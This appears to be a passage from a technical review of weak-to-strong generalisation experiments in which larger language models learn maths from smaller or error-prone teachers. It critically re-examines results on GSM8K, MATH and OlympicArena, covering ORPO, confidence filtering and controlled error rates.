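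For DPO's losses, Yang and colleagues point to earlier work that blames the lack of regularisation, meaning a term that keeps training from distorting the model. DPO works on the ratio between the probabilities of the two solutions, so its loss can fall even when both solutions become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. ORPO adds an ordinary fine-tuning term. In the form given in *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares several such methods, the loss for one pair is

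$$L = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

Here *y_w* is the preferred solution and *y_l* the rejected one. *p* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to a solution's tokens, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term is the fine-tuning loss on the preferred solution, averaged over its tokens.

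Suppose the model gives the preferred solution a typical token probability of 0.8 and the rejected one 0.5. The odds are then 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and with λ at 1, each term of the loss is about 0.22. If the probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio of the odds is still 4, so the comparison term doesn't change, but the first term rises to 0.69. ORPO therefore penalises a model for becoming less likely to produce the preferred solutions, even when the odds ratio stays the same. *ORPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, argues that comparing probabilities directly can suppress the rejected text too strongly when a single loss combines both kinds of training, and that comparing odds is gentler.

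This explanation is plausible, but the scores support it only modestly. With the three teachers, ORPO gains 5, 9 and 11 problems over the starting point, all within about one standard error. Its leads over DPO are larger, at 15, 22 and 18 problems. Yang and colleagues also tried three values of ORPO's weight, and if they chose among them by test score, ORPO's results are slightly too high.

### Easy and hard problems

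Yang and colleagues also break down the MATH results by difficulty. They make one claim about the easiest problems and one about the hardest, but neither concerns a student after full weak fine-tuning. Their chart compares the teacher and the gold-trained student with the student at two later stages, after training on the filtered solutions from both models and after ORPO.

The first claim is that Llama 2 7B scored only 6.98% on level 1 problems while its student scored above 30%. Level 1 has 43 test problems, so the teacher solved three and the student at least 13. That gap is nearly three standard errors, which makes it one of the firmer results on MATH. The researchers do not say which of the two stages produced it, or give the student's level 1 score before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the student scored 11.4% across all levels with four examples in its prompt, so it could probably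 already solve a fair number of the easiest problems.

The second claim, which applies only after ORPO, is that the student passed the strong ceiling on levels 4 and 5. The chart has no printed values, but the overall scores limit the possible results. The gold-trained student solved 89 of the 500 problems, and the ORPO students solved 75, 80 and 85. Any ORPO student that beat the gold-trained one on the 262 problems at levels 4 and 5 must have trailed it by more on the other 238. With Llama 2 7B as teacher, for example, a lead of five problems on levels 4 and 5 would mean a deficit of 19 on levels 1 to 3.

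Scores on the hardest problems are also low, so a small lead could easily be due to chance. If two models each solve about 10% of the 262 problems, the standard error of the difference is about seven problems, so a lead would need to be about 14 problems to be convincing.

The two students also received different amounts of training. The ORPO student went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, while the gold-trained student went through only supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues take the result as a sign that learning from incorrect solutions works, but to test that, they would have to give the gold-trained student the same preference optimisation stage.

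### OlympicArena

Llama 3 70B could already show most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH from a few examples, so the researchers needed a harder test. They chose *OlympicArena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which all three of them had helped to build. It contains 11,163 problems from 62 competitions, in English and Chinese. Mathematics is one of its seven subjects, and the others are physics, chemistry, biology, geography, astronomy and computer science. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 39.97% overall and 28.67% on mathematics.

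Yang and colleagues kept the English problems, except those that ask for code or whose answers need an expert to judge. This left 6,020 training problems without solutions and 313 test problems with final answers. Because the training problems have no gold solutions, the experiment has no strong ceiling and no PGR.

Some of the problems also depend on pictures, which the Llama 3 models of the time could not process. Huang and colleagues count 4,960 problems with images and 4,109 problems in Chinese, so at least 851 of the 7,054 English problems have an image and at most 6,203 are text only. The experiment used 6,333 problems, so at least 130 of them came with an image, and the real number is probably much higher.

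The teacher was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. This time the researchers did not first train it on gold solutions. The student was the 70-billion-parameter base model. The numbers of problems solved in the table below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Solved, out of 313 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (teacher) | 37 | 11.82% |
| Llama 3 70B, four teacher solutions in its prompt | 27 | 8.63% |
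| Llama 3 70B, full weak fine-tuning | 39 | 12.46% |
| Llama 3 70B, best copy with the agreement filter | 41 | 13.10% |
| Llama 3 70B, after preference optimisation | 49 | 15.65% |

After full weak fine-tuning, the student solved two more problems than its teacher. The first round of the agreement filter, which used only 746 training solutions, added one more problem, and the second round added another. None of these gains is large enough to distinguish from no change.

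The low score with few-shot prompting is surprising, because on GSM8K the same technique had brought out much of Llama 2 70B's ability. The mixture of subjects may be part of the reason. OlympicArena has 13 types of answer, from multiple choice to mathematical expressions, and four random examples can illustrate only a few of them. Training on the student's own solutions also worked less well than training on the teacher's, the reverse of the usual GSM8K result. After the first round, the copy trained on the student's solutions scored 9.58%, against 12.78% for the copy trained on the teacher's. That difference is ten problems, so it too may be due to chance.

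Yang and colleagues present the final score, 3.19 points above full weak fine-tuning, as evidence that their method is robust and carries over to conditions closer to the future ones they have in mind. That lead is ten problems, and its standard error would be about 2.8 points if the two models' successes were unrelated. The final student leads its teacher by 12 problems, or 1.4 standard errors, and the prompted model by 22 problems, or 2.7 standard errors. Only the last of these three leads would rarely arise by chance. The test would need about 950 problems, three times as many as it had, for a lead of 3.19 points at these accuracies to reach two standard errors.

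## Chat-tuned teachers for Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B

On GSM8K and MATH, Yang and colleagues made their own teachers by fine-tuning small models on gold solutions. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead used ready-made chat models as teachers. Llama 3 8B Instruct taught Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat taught DeepSeek 67B. "Overfitting" in the title means that a student learns its teacher's mistakes.

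Both students were base models, which have had only pretraining. Chat models have also had post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and answer questions. According to Meta's April 2024 model card, Llama 3's post-training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the data included more than 10 million human-annotated examples.

The rest of the setup is close to that of Yang and colleagues, with the same training questions and test problems. Shi and colleagues retrained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA. They made two passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 110 updates on GSM8K and 94 on MATH. Llama 3 8B Instruct did worse than they expected without a worked example in its prompt, so they added one.

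### What "weak" means for a chat model

Shi and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" to describe a model's potential, so a small chat model still counts as weak even when it outscores a large base model without fine-tuning. They use chat models as teachers because this avoids having to train one and because chat models write more natural answers.

Published scores roughly show how much post-training adds. The base-model scores below come from Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), and the chat-model scores come from Meta. Both organisations used few-shot prompting, but with different prompts, so small gaps between scores mean little.

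| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 56.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (the teacher) | 79.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, base (the student) | 83.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 93.0% | 50.4% |

On GSM8K, post-training lifted the 8B teacher almost to the level of the student, the 70B base model. The teacher is therefore "weak" only in size, and the student has little room to improve on it. On MATH, post-training closed less than half of the gap. With a few examples in its prompt, the student outscores the teacher on both tests without any fine-tuning.

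A chat teacher also makes a gain harder to interpret. Chat models learn in post-training to lay out steps and state a final answer, and their solutions show a base model how to do the same. A student that learns only this may score much higher without having learned any mathematics. Shi and colleagues do not report the untrained students' scores under their own test conditions, so readers cannot tell how much of each gain comes from learning to present answers this way.

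The teacher may also have already seen gold solutions to the problems it solves for the student, because outside researchers can't control what a released chat model was trained on. Meta mentions publicly available instruction datasets in its model card but doesn't list them, and they could include GSM8K's training problems.

### Full weak fine-tuning

All four students scored higher than their teachers after training on every solution.

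| Student and test | Teacher | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.80% | 75.20% | 80.36% | 7.19% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 36.17% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.36% | 62.39% | 75.66% | 51.39% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 65.85% |

The main text of the paper gives the Llama 3 student's MATH score as 18.2%, which is a misprint. The appendix gives 27.2%, which matches the published PGR of 36.17%, or (27.2 − 23.8) / (33.2 − 23.8). A score of 18.2% would be below the teacher's and would give a PGR of about −60%. It would also fall below the range of the paper's chart, where the axis starts at 22%. Shi and colleagues describe an improvement on this test from 18.2% to 35.2% with their full method, but the correct starting score makes the gain eight points instead of seventeen.

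Chance could explain the Llama 3 students' leads. On GSM8K, the student solved five more of the 1,319 problems than its teacher. On MATH, it solved 17 more of the 500, a lead of 1.2 standard errors if the two models' successes were independent. The GSM8K PGR of 7.19% is especially imprecise because the floor and ceiling are only 5.6 points apart, so a shift of one standard error in the student's score changes the PGR by 21 percentage points.

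The DeepSeek results are much firmer. The DeepSeek student led its teacher by 185 problems (14 points) on GSM8K, more than seven standard errors, and by 27 problems on MATH, about two and a half standard errors. The GSM8K lead is larger than any Yang and colleagues found after full weak fine-tuning. The DeepSeek teacher was 27 points below the ceiling, so its student had far more room to improve.

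Fine-tuning may have made Llama 3 worse at math. In the *Qwen2 Technical Report*, the student scored 83.0% on GSM8K and 42.5% on MATH before fine-tuning, with a few examples in its prompt. After full weak fine-tuning it scored 75.2% and 27.2%, and even the copies trained on gold solutions reached only 80.36% and 33.2%. Shi and colleagues tested their students without examples, so the comparison is rough, but sampling error can't account for a 15-point difference on MATH. The pattern also matches Yang and colleagues' preliminary tests.

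### Filtering by self-consistency

To remove wrong solutions, Shi and colleagues had the teacher answer each training question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. They took the most common final answer as the teacher's answer and used its share of the ten attempts as a measure of confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{N_{\text{answer}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

They then set a threshold and trained the student only on questions where the teacher's confidence reached it. Suppose the teacher attempts the roommates problem ten times and answers 25 six times, 15 three times and 20 once. Its answer is 25, with a confidence of 60%. The question stays in the training set at a threshold of 60% and drops out at 70%.

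This filter needs only the teacher, unlike the agreement filter of Yang and colleagues, but it can't catch a mistake that the teacher makes every time. A teacher that always overlooks the word "twice" will answer 15 in all ten attempts, and its wrong solution will pass even the strictest threshold.

Shi and colleagues show that the share of correct answers rises steadily with the threshold. The axis of their chart starts at 75%, so the chart almost certainly describes Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K, the only case where the teacher was about that accurate to begin with. They include no similar chart for MATH, where the teachers were mostly wrong.

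The students' test scores at each threshold were as follows.

| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.20% | 27.2% | 62.39% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 79.37% | 27.2% | 68.68% | 21.2% |
| 40% | 79.51% | 29.8% | 70.96% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 78.99% | 30.0% | 69.74% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 80.07% | 31.4% | 70.35% | 15.8% |
| 70% | 80.28% | 34.4% | 71.11% | 16.4% |
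| 80% | 80.06% | 33.2% | 69.14% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 80.13% | 32.6% | 68.38% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 78.16% | 22.6% | 67.55% | not reported |

Every threshold helped on GSM8K. The best ones raised the Llama 3 student's score by 67 problems and the DeepSeek student's by 115, or about three and five standard errors. The choice of threshold hardly mattered for Llama 3, whose scores at thresholds between 30% and 90% differed by no more than 17 problems.

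The 30% threshold removes only the questions on which the teacher's answers were widely scattered, so it is surprising that it raised the Llama 3 student's score by 55 problems. Part of the gain may come from the voting. Shi and colleagues describe the unfiltered baseline as training directly on the teacher's answers, apparently one per question, while the filtered students learned from majority answers, which are usually more accurate. Training a student on the majority answers to all 7,000 questions would separate the effect of voting from that of discarding questions, but the paper does not include such a run.

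The threshold mattered a great deal on MATH. The Llama 3 student peaked at 34.4% with a threshold of 70%, then fell to 22.6% at 100%, slightly below its teacher. That is a loss of 59 problems, more than four standard errors. The DeepSeek student did best with a threshold of 30% and got worse as the threshold rose. At 90% it scored 12.0%, only three problems more than its teacher. A teacher that solves about a tenth of competition problems will seldom give the same answer nine times out of ten, so a high threshold probably left the student very little training data.

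The paper's headline scores use the best threshold in each column, which Shi and colleagues could identify only by scoring the students against gold answers. A threshold of 70% was best in three of the four columns, but in the fourth the DeepSeek student scored 16.4% with it, no better than without a filter. The researchers leave automatic threshold selection to future work.

### Fewer hard problems

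Filtering for the teacher's most confident answers leaves an easier set of training problems. On MATH's five-level scale, their average difficulty fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 at a threshold of 100%. The 500 test problems have an average level of 3.44 (calculated from the number at each level), so the full training set was about as hard as the test and the most strictly filtered one was much easier. Filtering also changed the mix of topics. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the teacher, counting and probability fell from 10.79% of the training problems to 4.31%.

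Shi and colleagues conclude that strict filtering hurts because it leaves the student too few hard or varied problems to train on. They connect this with a theory by Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, in which a student can surpass its teacher partly by extending what it learns to questions the teacher can't handle.

A stricter threshold also makes the training set smaller, which weakens the evidence for this explanation. The paper gives the make-up of each filtered set but not its size. If only 1,000 solutions passed the filter, two passes in batches of 128 would be about 16 updates, which might be too few for a base model to learn even the form of an answer. A fair test would compare the filtered set with a random set that has the same size and accuracy but keeps the original mix of levels.

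The Llama 3 student reached its best score at 70%, even though the filter had already removed many of the hard problems at that point. Easier problems may even help some students. *Trust Functions* (2026) tested a learned filter on chess puzzles with known difficulty ratings. For students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, matching the filter's easier mix of puzzles without making the labels more accurate recovered part of the filter's benefit.

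### Relabelling the discarded problems

In a second stage, the student trained on the filtered solutions answers the discarded questions. Shi and colleagues apply the same kind of confidence filter to these answers, add those that pass to the first training set, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the combination. The best final scores for Llama 3 were 81.50% on GSM8K (PGR 120.50%) and 35.2% on MATH (PGR 121.28%). For DeepSeek they were 72.94% on GSM8K (PGR 90.04%) and 21.8% on MATH (PGR 126.83%). Three of the four students therefore passed the strong ceiling, but by no more than 15 problems. The gains over the best first-stage scores are also small, between 3 and 24 problems, and each final score is the best of at least 13 combinations of thresholds.

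The researchers say the second stage consistently improves performance, but their tables show exceptions. For Llama 3 on MATH, 11 of the 15 combinations scored lower than the first-stage student that had relabelled the questions.

The second stage looks more useful when the first has discarded too much. Shi and colleagues retested some of the DeepSeek students on 5,000 MATH problems, where the standard error of a score near 20% is about 0.6 points. Students trained only on first-stage data scored 19.96% at a threshold of 30%, 17.58% at 40% and 16.84% at 50%, which confirmed that a low threshold suits this teacher. Adding relabelled questions raised the score at the 50% threshold to between 18.38% and 20.50%, depending on the second threshold.

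The headline result also shrank on the larger test. The student that had scored 21.8% on the 500 problems scored 20.9% on the 5,000, against a ceiling of 20.12%, and its PGR fell from 127% to 107%. Its remaining lead over the gold-trained copy is about one standard error. A drop like this is expected when researchers pick the best of many students on a small test.

Shi and colleagues also tried both stages with Qwen students on three classification tasks: science questions, paraphrases and ethical judgements. Accuracy rose by about one point at most, far less than on mathematics. They suggest that the confidence measure was less suitable for these tasks because it came from the teacher's raw output scores for each label rather than from repeated attempts at the problem.

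### Worked solutions and bare answers

To test whether the student needs the worked steps, Shi and colleagues also repeated full weak fine-tuning with final answers alone. The results on GSM8K were as follows.

| Model | Worked solutions | Bare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.80% | 14.60% |
| Student | 75.20% | 13.64% |
| Strong ceiling | 80.36% | 30.93% |
| PGR | 7.19% | −5.87% |

On MATH, the student trained on worked solutions scored 27.2% against its teacher's 23.8%, as before. The student trained only on final answers scored 11.4%, with a published PGR of −31.8%. The researchers conclude that written steps are essential, because the students trained on them beat their teachers and the other students did worse than theirs.

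The published table has several errors. Its caption attributes the results to DeepSeek, but the scores for worked solutions exactly match those reported for Llama 3 elsewhere in the paper. The scores for bare answers are presumably also from Llama 3, since the researchers say they repeated the same baseline settings, but no other table confirms this.

The MATH figures for bare answers are also wrong. The table lists a teacher score of 14.6% and a ceiling of 30.93%, the same as for GSM8K. A score of 30.93% is impossible on a test of 500 problems, where every score is a multiple of 0.2%. The two figures would also give a PGR of about −20% instead of −31.8%. The negative PGR suggests that the student did worse than its teacher, but the size of the gap is unknown.

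The GSM8K results do not support such a sharp contrast. The student trained on worked solutions solved five more problems than its teacher, and the student trained on bare answers solved 13 fewer. Both differences are well within sampling error, so each student performed about as well as its teacher.

When Llama 3 70B had to answer without writing any steps, the copy trained on gold answers (the ceiling) solved 408 problems, while the copy trained on the teacher's bare answers solved only 180. The larger model could evidently do much better than its teacher in this format, but full weak fine-tuning brought out none of that advantage.

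Shi and colleagues say written steps help because the student can check each one and learn how to break a problem down, whereas a wrong bare answer teaches nothing useful. The contrast with bare answers is plausible, since a wrong solution can still be partly right. But the fine-tuning loss does not check steps, so it also rewards imitating the wrong ones.

The number of wrong answers in the training data may matter just as much. Llama 3 8B Instruct was right about three-quarters of the time when it wrote out its steps and about one time in seven when it did not. The paper calls the bare answers "manually constructed" without specifying whether the researchers cut them out of worked solutions or had the teacher answer directly. If the teacher answered directly, the two students' training data differed in accuracy as well as format. Keeping only the final answers from the worked solutions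 would hold the error rate constant.

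## Teachers with controlled error rates on hard problems

In the experiments so far, the training data contained whatever errors the small teacher made. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) controlled the share of wrong solutions, varying it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a student on each version of the data.

The aim was to find the best way to use a teacher that often fails on hard problems. The teacher can solve the hard problems anyway, which gives training data as hard as the test but with many wrong solutions. Alternatively, it can solve subproblems taken from the hard ones, which gives solutions that are more often correct but easier than the test problems.

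### A hard problem and its subproblems

One of the paper's hard problems involves two sequences. The first, *aₙ*, is arithmetic, with first term 1 and nonzero common difference *d*. Its first, second and fifth terms form a geometric sequence. The first *n* terms of the second sequence, *bₙ*, add up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. The task is to find formulas for both sequences, then sum the first *n* terms of a third, *cₙ* = 2^*aₙ* + log₂ *bₙ*. The solution has three parts.

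1. The geometric condition gives (1 + *d*)² = 1 + 4*d*, so *d* is 0 or 2. Since *d* can't be 0, it is 2, and *aₙ* = 2*n* − 1.
2. Subtracting one running total from the next gives *bₙ* = (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2) − (2ⁿ − 2) = 2ⁿ.
3. Therefore *cₙ* = 2²ⁿ⁻¹ + *n*, and the sum of its first *n* terms is

$$T_n = \frac{2^{2n+1} - 2}{3} + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned this into two subproblems. The first is to find the formula for *aₙ*, given *d* = 2. The second is to find the fifth term of *bₙ*, which is 62 − 30 = 32. (The paper prints the first subproblem's question above the second one's solution, apparently by mistake.) The subproblems are easier partly because the student doesn't have to work out *d*, or combine the two sequences and sum the result.

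Even the gold solutions can contain bad steps. In another example, the problem is to find the values of *m* for which the equation *x*² + (*m* − 1)*x* + 1 = 0 has a solution between 0 and 2. The gold solution unnecessarily requires *m* to be at least −3/2. When *m* is −2, for instance, the equation has a solution near 0.38. The final answer includes −2, which contradicts the earlier step. One of the two subproblems requires the student to carry out this unnecessary step.

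### Setting the error rate

He and colleagues collected about 42,000 hard problems and 67,000 subproblems. More than half came from Chinese school exercises, and most of the rest were synthetic competition-style problems. For each one, a model wrote three solutions. If all three were right, the researchers dropped the problem. If some were right, they kept one correct solution and one wrong one. If all were wrong, they kept a wrong one and had a model rewrite the gold solution in the same style. To get an outcome error rate (the share of solutions with a wrong final answer) of 20%, they used the wrong version for 20% of the problems.

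The paper is inconsistent about which model wrote the solutions to the hard problems. The method section names GPT-4o, but later sections name the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers also checked 60 of the supposedly wrong solutions to hard problems by hand. Six failed the check, mostly because they were correct. A training set with a nominal error rate of 100% therefore probably included a few thousand correct solutions.

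The student was Llama 3 8B. Before the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned it on 164,162 solutions to easier problems, including levels 1 to 3 of MATH. They tested it on 1,214 problems: the usual 500 from MATH, 213 mathematics problems from OlympicArena, 163 from an Indian engineering entrance exam (JEE-Bench), 220 from the American SAT and 118 from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam.

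### Wrong solutions to hard problems against correct solutions to subproblems

Hard problems made better training data than subproblems on all five tests. Training on hard problems with 90% of the solutions wrong beat training on subproblems with 10% wrong by about 11 points on MATH and 16.9 points on the Gaokao. Both leads are around three standard errors or more. On several tests, training on the hard problems with 90% wrong solutions also beat training on subproblems with only correct solutions.

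The outcome error rate made little difference. Across all error rates, MATH scores varied by 4.6 points for students trained on hard problems and by 9.4 points for those trained on subproblems. He et al. conclude that training on hard problems is more robust to errors. But if eleven equally good students each took a separate 500-problem test, the gap between their highest and lowest scores would typically be about seven points by chance. These students shared a test, which reduces the expected gap, so the 9.4-point range may include a real decline, but the 4.6-point range is no evidence that wrong answers hurt.

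He and colleagues explain the advantage of hard problems by the share of faulty steps in wrong solutions. In a small sample, a wrong solution to a hard problem had on average 1.36 faulty steps out of 13.08, or about 10%, while a wrong solution to a subproblem had 1.14 out of 5.96, or about 19%. This difference may matter when the outcome error rates are equal, but it can't explain why training on hard problems with a 90% outcome error rate gave better results on several tests than training on fully correct subproblems. About 9% of all the steps in that hard set were faulty, compared with almost none in the subproblem set.

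Other differences are more likely explanations. The hard solutions include the connecting steps that the subproblems leave out. They also contain more steps in total, about 550,000 compared with about 400,000. And the student had already trained on more than 160,000 easier problems, so it may have had little left to learn from subproblems. Neither the text nor the tables give the student's score before the main experiment, so it isn't clear how much either kind of data raised it.

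### Correct solutions to easy problems

Two earlier papers found that easy training data works almost as well as hard data. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

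The three terms are scores on hard questions after supervision with easy data, after supervision with hard data, and without supervision. The ratio was usually between 70% and 100% on four datasets. One of these was GSM8K, where easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven.

"Supervision" here often meant few-shot prompting with eight or ten examples. Yang and colleagues found that even four mostly wrong solutions could bring Llama 2 70B to roughly its ordinary level on GSM8K. If a few examples mainly show the model what kind of answer to give, their difficulty may not matter much.

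Hase and colleagues also found that easy data can be better than hard data when the hard data has more labelling errors, whereas He and colleagues found that hard problems were better even with many more errors. The type of answer may explain the difference. Three of the four datasets Hase and colleagues used have multiple-choice or yes-or-no answers, and a wrong label of this kind contains no correct steps to learn from.

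Sun, Yu and colleagues (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, 2024) came closer to the experiment of He and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llemma, a language model for mathematics, on correct solutions to MATH problems from either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels. With solutions written by ChatGPT, the 34-billion-parameter version scored 32.2% after training on the easy levels and 35.4% after training on all five. The gaps in the other three comparisons were between 0.8 and 1.4 points, and none of the four gaps is much larger than one standard error. Nearly half of the test problems also came from levels 1 to 3, which makes training on the easy levels look better than it would on hard problems alone.

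These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose student had already trained on levels 1 to 3 before the main experiment. They compared two ways of continuing after this easy training, and the easy option consisted of fragments of problems.

Sun and colleagues had more success using easy problems to train an evaluator, a model that scores solutions. The evaluator could then score attempts at levels 4 and 5, for which they used no gold solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on MATH after reinforcement learning guided by this evaluator, compared with 31.4% for the best copy fine-tuned on all five levels.

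More recent work gives less support for training on easy data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the examples in six datasets by how thousands of language models performed on them. Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved results across the full range of difficulty. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which used reinforcement learning, models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels did best on a test balanced across all five, and models trained on easier levels did not generalise to harder ones.

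### Wrong answers and wrong steps

The outcome error rate treats all wrong solutions alike, whether they contain one slip or nothing but mistakes. He and colleagues therefore also measured the step error rate, which they averaged over *N* wrong solutions from each teacher:

$$\text{step error rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{faulty steps in solution } i}{\text{all steps in solution } i}$$

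A step counts as faulty if its logic is wrong or if it is unrelated to the steps before it. A step that correctly uses a wrong number from earlier does not count. In the roommates problem, for example, overlooking the word "twice" is a faulty step, but correctly adding 10 and 5 afterwards is not.

One of the paper's examples asks for every possible value of

$$\frac{a}{|a|} + \frac{b}{|b|} + \frac{c}{|c|} + \frac{d}{|d|} + \frac{abcd}{|abcd|}$$

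where none of the four numbers is zero. Each fraction is 1 or −1, and the correct values are 5, 1 and −3. GPT-4o-mini correctly derived one formula for an even number of positive values and another for an odd number, then used the even formula in two odd cases. That made 2 of its 18 steps faulty. An early version of Command R, a model from the company Cohere, wrote 14 steps, all of them faulty. Both solutions have the wrong final answer and add equally to the outcome error rate, but their step error rates are 11% and 100%.

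In long solutions, the outcome error rate also stops distinguishing between bad teachers. Suppose every step has the same independent chance *e* of being faulty, and any faulty step ruins the answer. The share of wrong answers among solutions of *n* steps is then

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With 13 steps, this comes to about 75% when *e* is 10%, 99% when it is 30%, and almost exactly 100% when it is 60%.

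To test whether faulty steps affect the student, He and colleagues had four other models write solutions to the same hard problems. They compared each resulting student with one trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions at a similar outcome error rate. The August 2024 version of Command R got 87.7% of answers wrong, and its student scored 32.8% on MATH. GPT-4o-mini's student scored 44.8% at an outcome error rate of 90%, nearly four standard errors higher.

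For three of the teachers, He and colleagues also report scores after adding the same subproblem solutions, 10% of them wrong, to the training set.

| Teacher for hard problems | Outcome error rate | Step error rate | MATH | Gaokao | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 11.7% | 46.8% | 37.3% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 81.7% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 23.7% | 54.5% |
| Command R, March 2024 | 91.3% | 62.6% | 24.6% | 5.1% | 47.7% |

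(The paper also gives 87.7% as the outcome error rate in the last row, but that is the August version's figure.)

The students' scores fall as the step error rate rises, but the teachers also differ in other ways. The GPT-4o-mini sets had correct solutions to a random share of the hard problems, including some that GPT-4o-mini could not solve, while the other teachers' sets had correct solutions only to problems that those teachers could solve. The scores also don't follow the step error rates closely. The August version of Command R had a step error rate of 40.0%, higher than Llama 3 70B Instruct's, yet its student did slightly better on MATH without any subproblems than Llama's did with them.

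The step error rates are rough estimates, because the researchers got them by reading 60 wrong solutions per teacher themselves. In a printed example about a triangle, they marked a valid step by GPT-4o-mini as faulty and its final answer of 90° as a correct step, although the angle is 60°, so the two mistakes cancel out in the count of faulty steps.

He and colleagues suggest that future work vary the faulty steps while keeping the same teacher, which would be a cleaner test. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment. Gemma 2 27B, a chat-tuned Google model, wrote the solutions, and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B learned from them. The researchers started with solutions that had correct final answers and replaced a growing share with deliberately flawed ones full of invented formulas and false lemmas.

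| Share of flawed solutions | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Here accuracy fell steadily, unlike in the results of He and colleagues. A student trained only on deliberately flawed solutions did worse than before training, when it scored 12% with no examples and 17% with four. A student trained only on the teacher's ordinary wrong solutions scored 19%, which was 11 points (about five standard errors) higher than the student trained on deliberately flawed ones, although both training sets had an outcome error rate of 100%. All of these scores are slightly too high because each is the best the student reached at any point in training. Even so, this result is stronger evidence than the comparison between teachers that the content of wrong solutions matters, although few real teachers would write solutions as bad as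 the deliberately flawed ones.

How far an error spreads may also matter. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) added errors to worked solutions of algorithmic tasks. Models fine-tuned on these solutions coped well with many isolated errors but struggled with a lower rate of errors that carried through later steps. The step error rate of He and colleagues does not capture this difference because it counts only the step where a mistake starts.

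*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) controls the errors more tightly. A chosen share of training examples begins with exactly one planted error, either in calculation or in reasoning. The model trains by reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer, so it gains nothing by copying the error, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would train it to do so.

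### Combining hard problems and subproblems

He and colleagues also trained students on hard problems and subproblems together, and report that this usually helped. In the mixture they single out, 50% of the hard-problem solutions and 10% of the subproblem solutions were wrong. The student trained on this mixture scored 48.6% on MATH, compared with 47.8% for a student trained on the hard problems alone, 45.0% for one trained on them for twice as long, and 48.4% for one that also trained on rephrased versions of them.

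On MATH, adding subproblems produced four more correct answers than training on the hard problems alone, and one more than rephrasing. Across all five tests, the student trained on the mixture solved about 477 of the 1,214 problems, compared with 470 for the student trained on hard problems alone. The standard error of that difference would be about 24 problems if the two students' successes were unrelated.

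The results columns for hard problems alone at 80% wrong and for the mixture at 20% and 10% are identical. The first is probably correct, because its MATH score of 43.2% is 4.6 points below the 47.8% at a 50% error rate, which matches the range that He and colleagues report. Excluding the duplicated mixture, each of the remaining six did better than the corresponding hard problems alone, by 4 to 41 problems. The largest gain, 1.7 standard errors, came from adding subproblems with 10% wrong to hard problems with 80% wrong. But the paper gives two different sets of scores for that mixture, and the other set puts the gain at about 26 problems. Adding subproblems may well help a little, but these tests are too small to show it reliably.

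### Strong teachers that make mistakes

He and colleagues call their teachers weak because these models fail on most of the training problems. They fail partly because the researchers dropped every problem that the model solved three times out of three. The teachers were not weak by the definition used in weak-to-strong experiments. Llama 3 70B Instruct, for example, scores more than twice as high on MATH as the student's base model. The student learned from more capable models, as did the Gemma student of Chandra and colleagues. Even a wrong solution from such a teacher may contain good steps that the student could not have written.

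The controlled errors are also spread across problems differently from a real small model's errors. He and colleagues chose at random which problems would have wrong solutions, so a student that saw a mistake on one problem probably saw correct work on a similar one. A small model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it can't handle geometric sequences, it will get most such problems wrong, and the student will see few correct solutions to offset the wrong ones.

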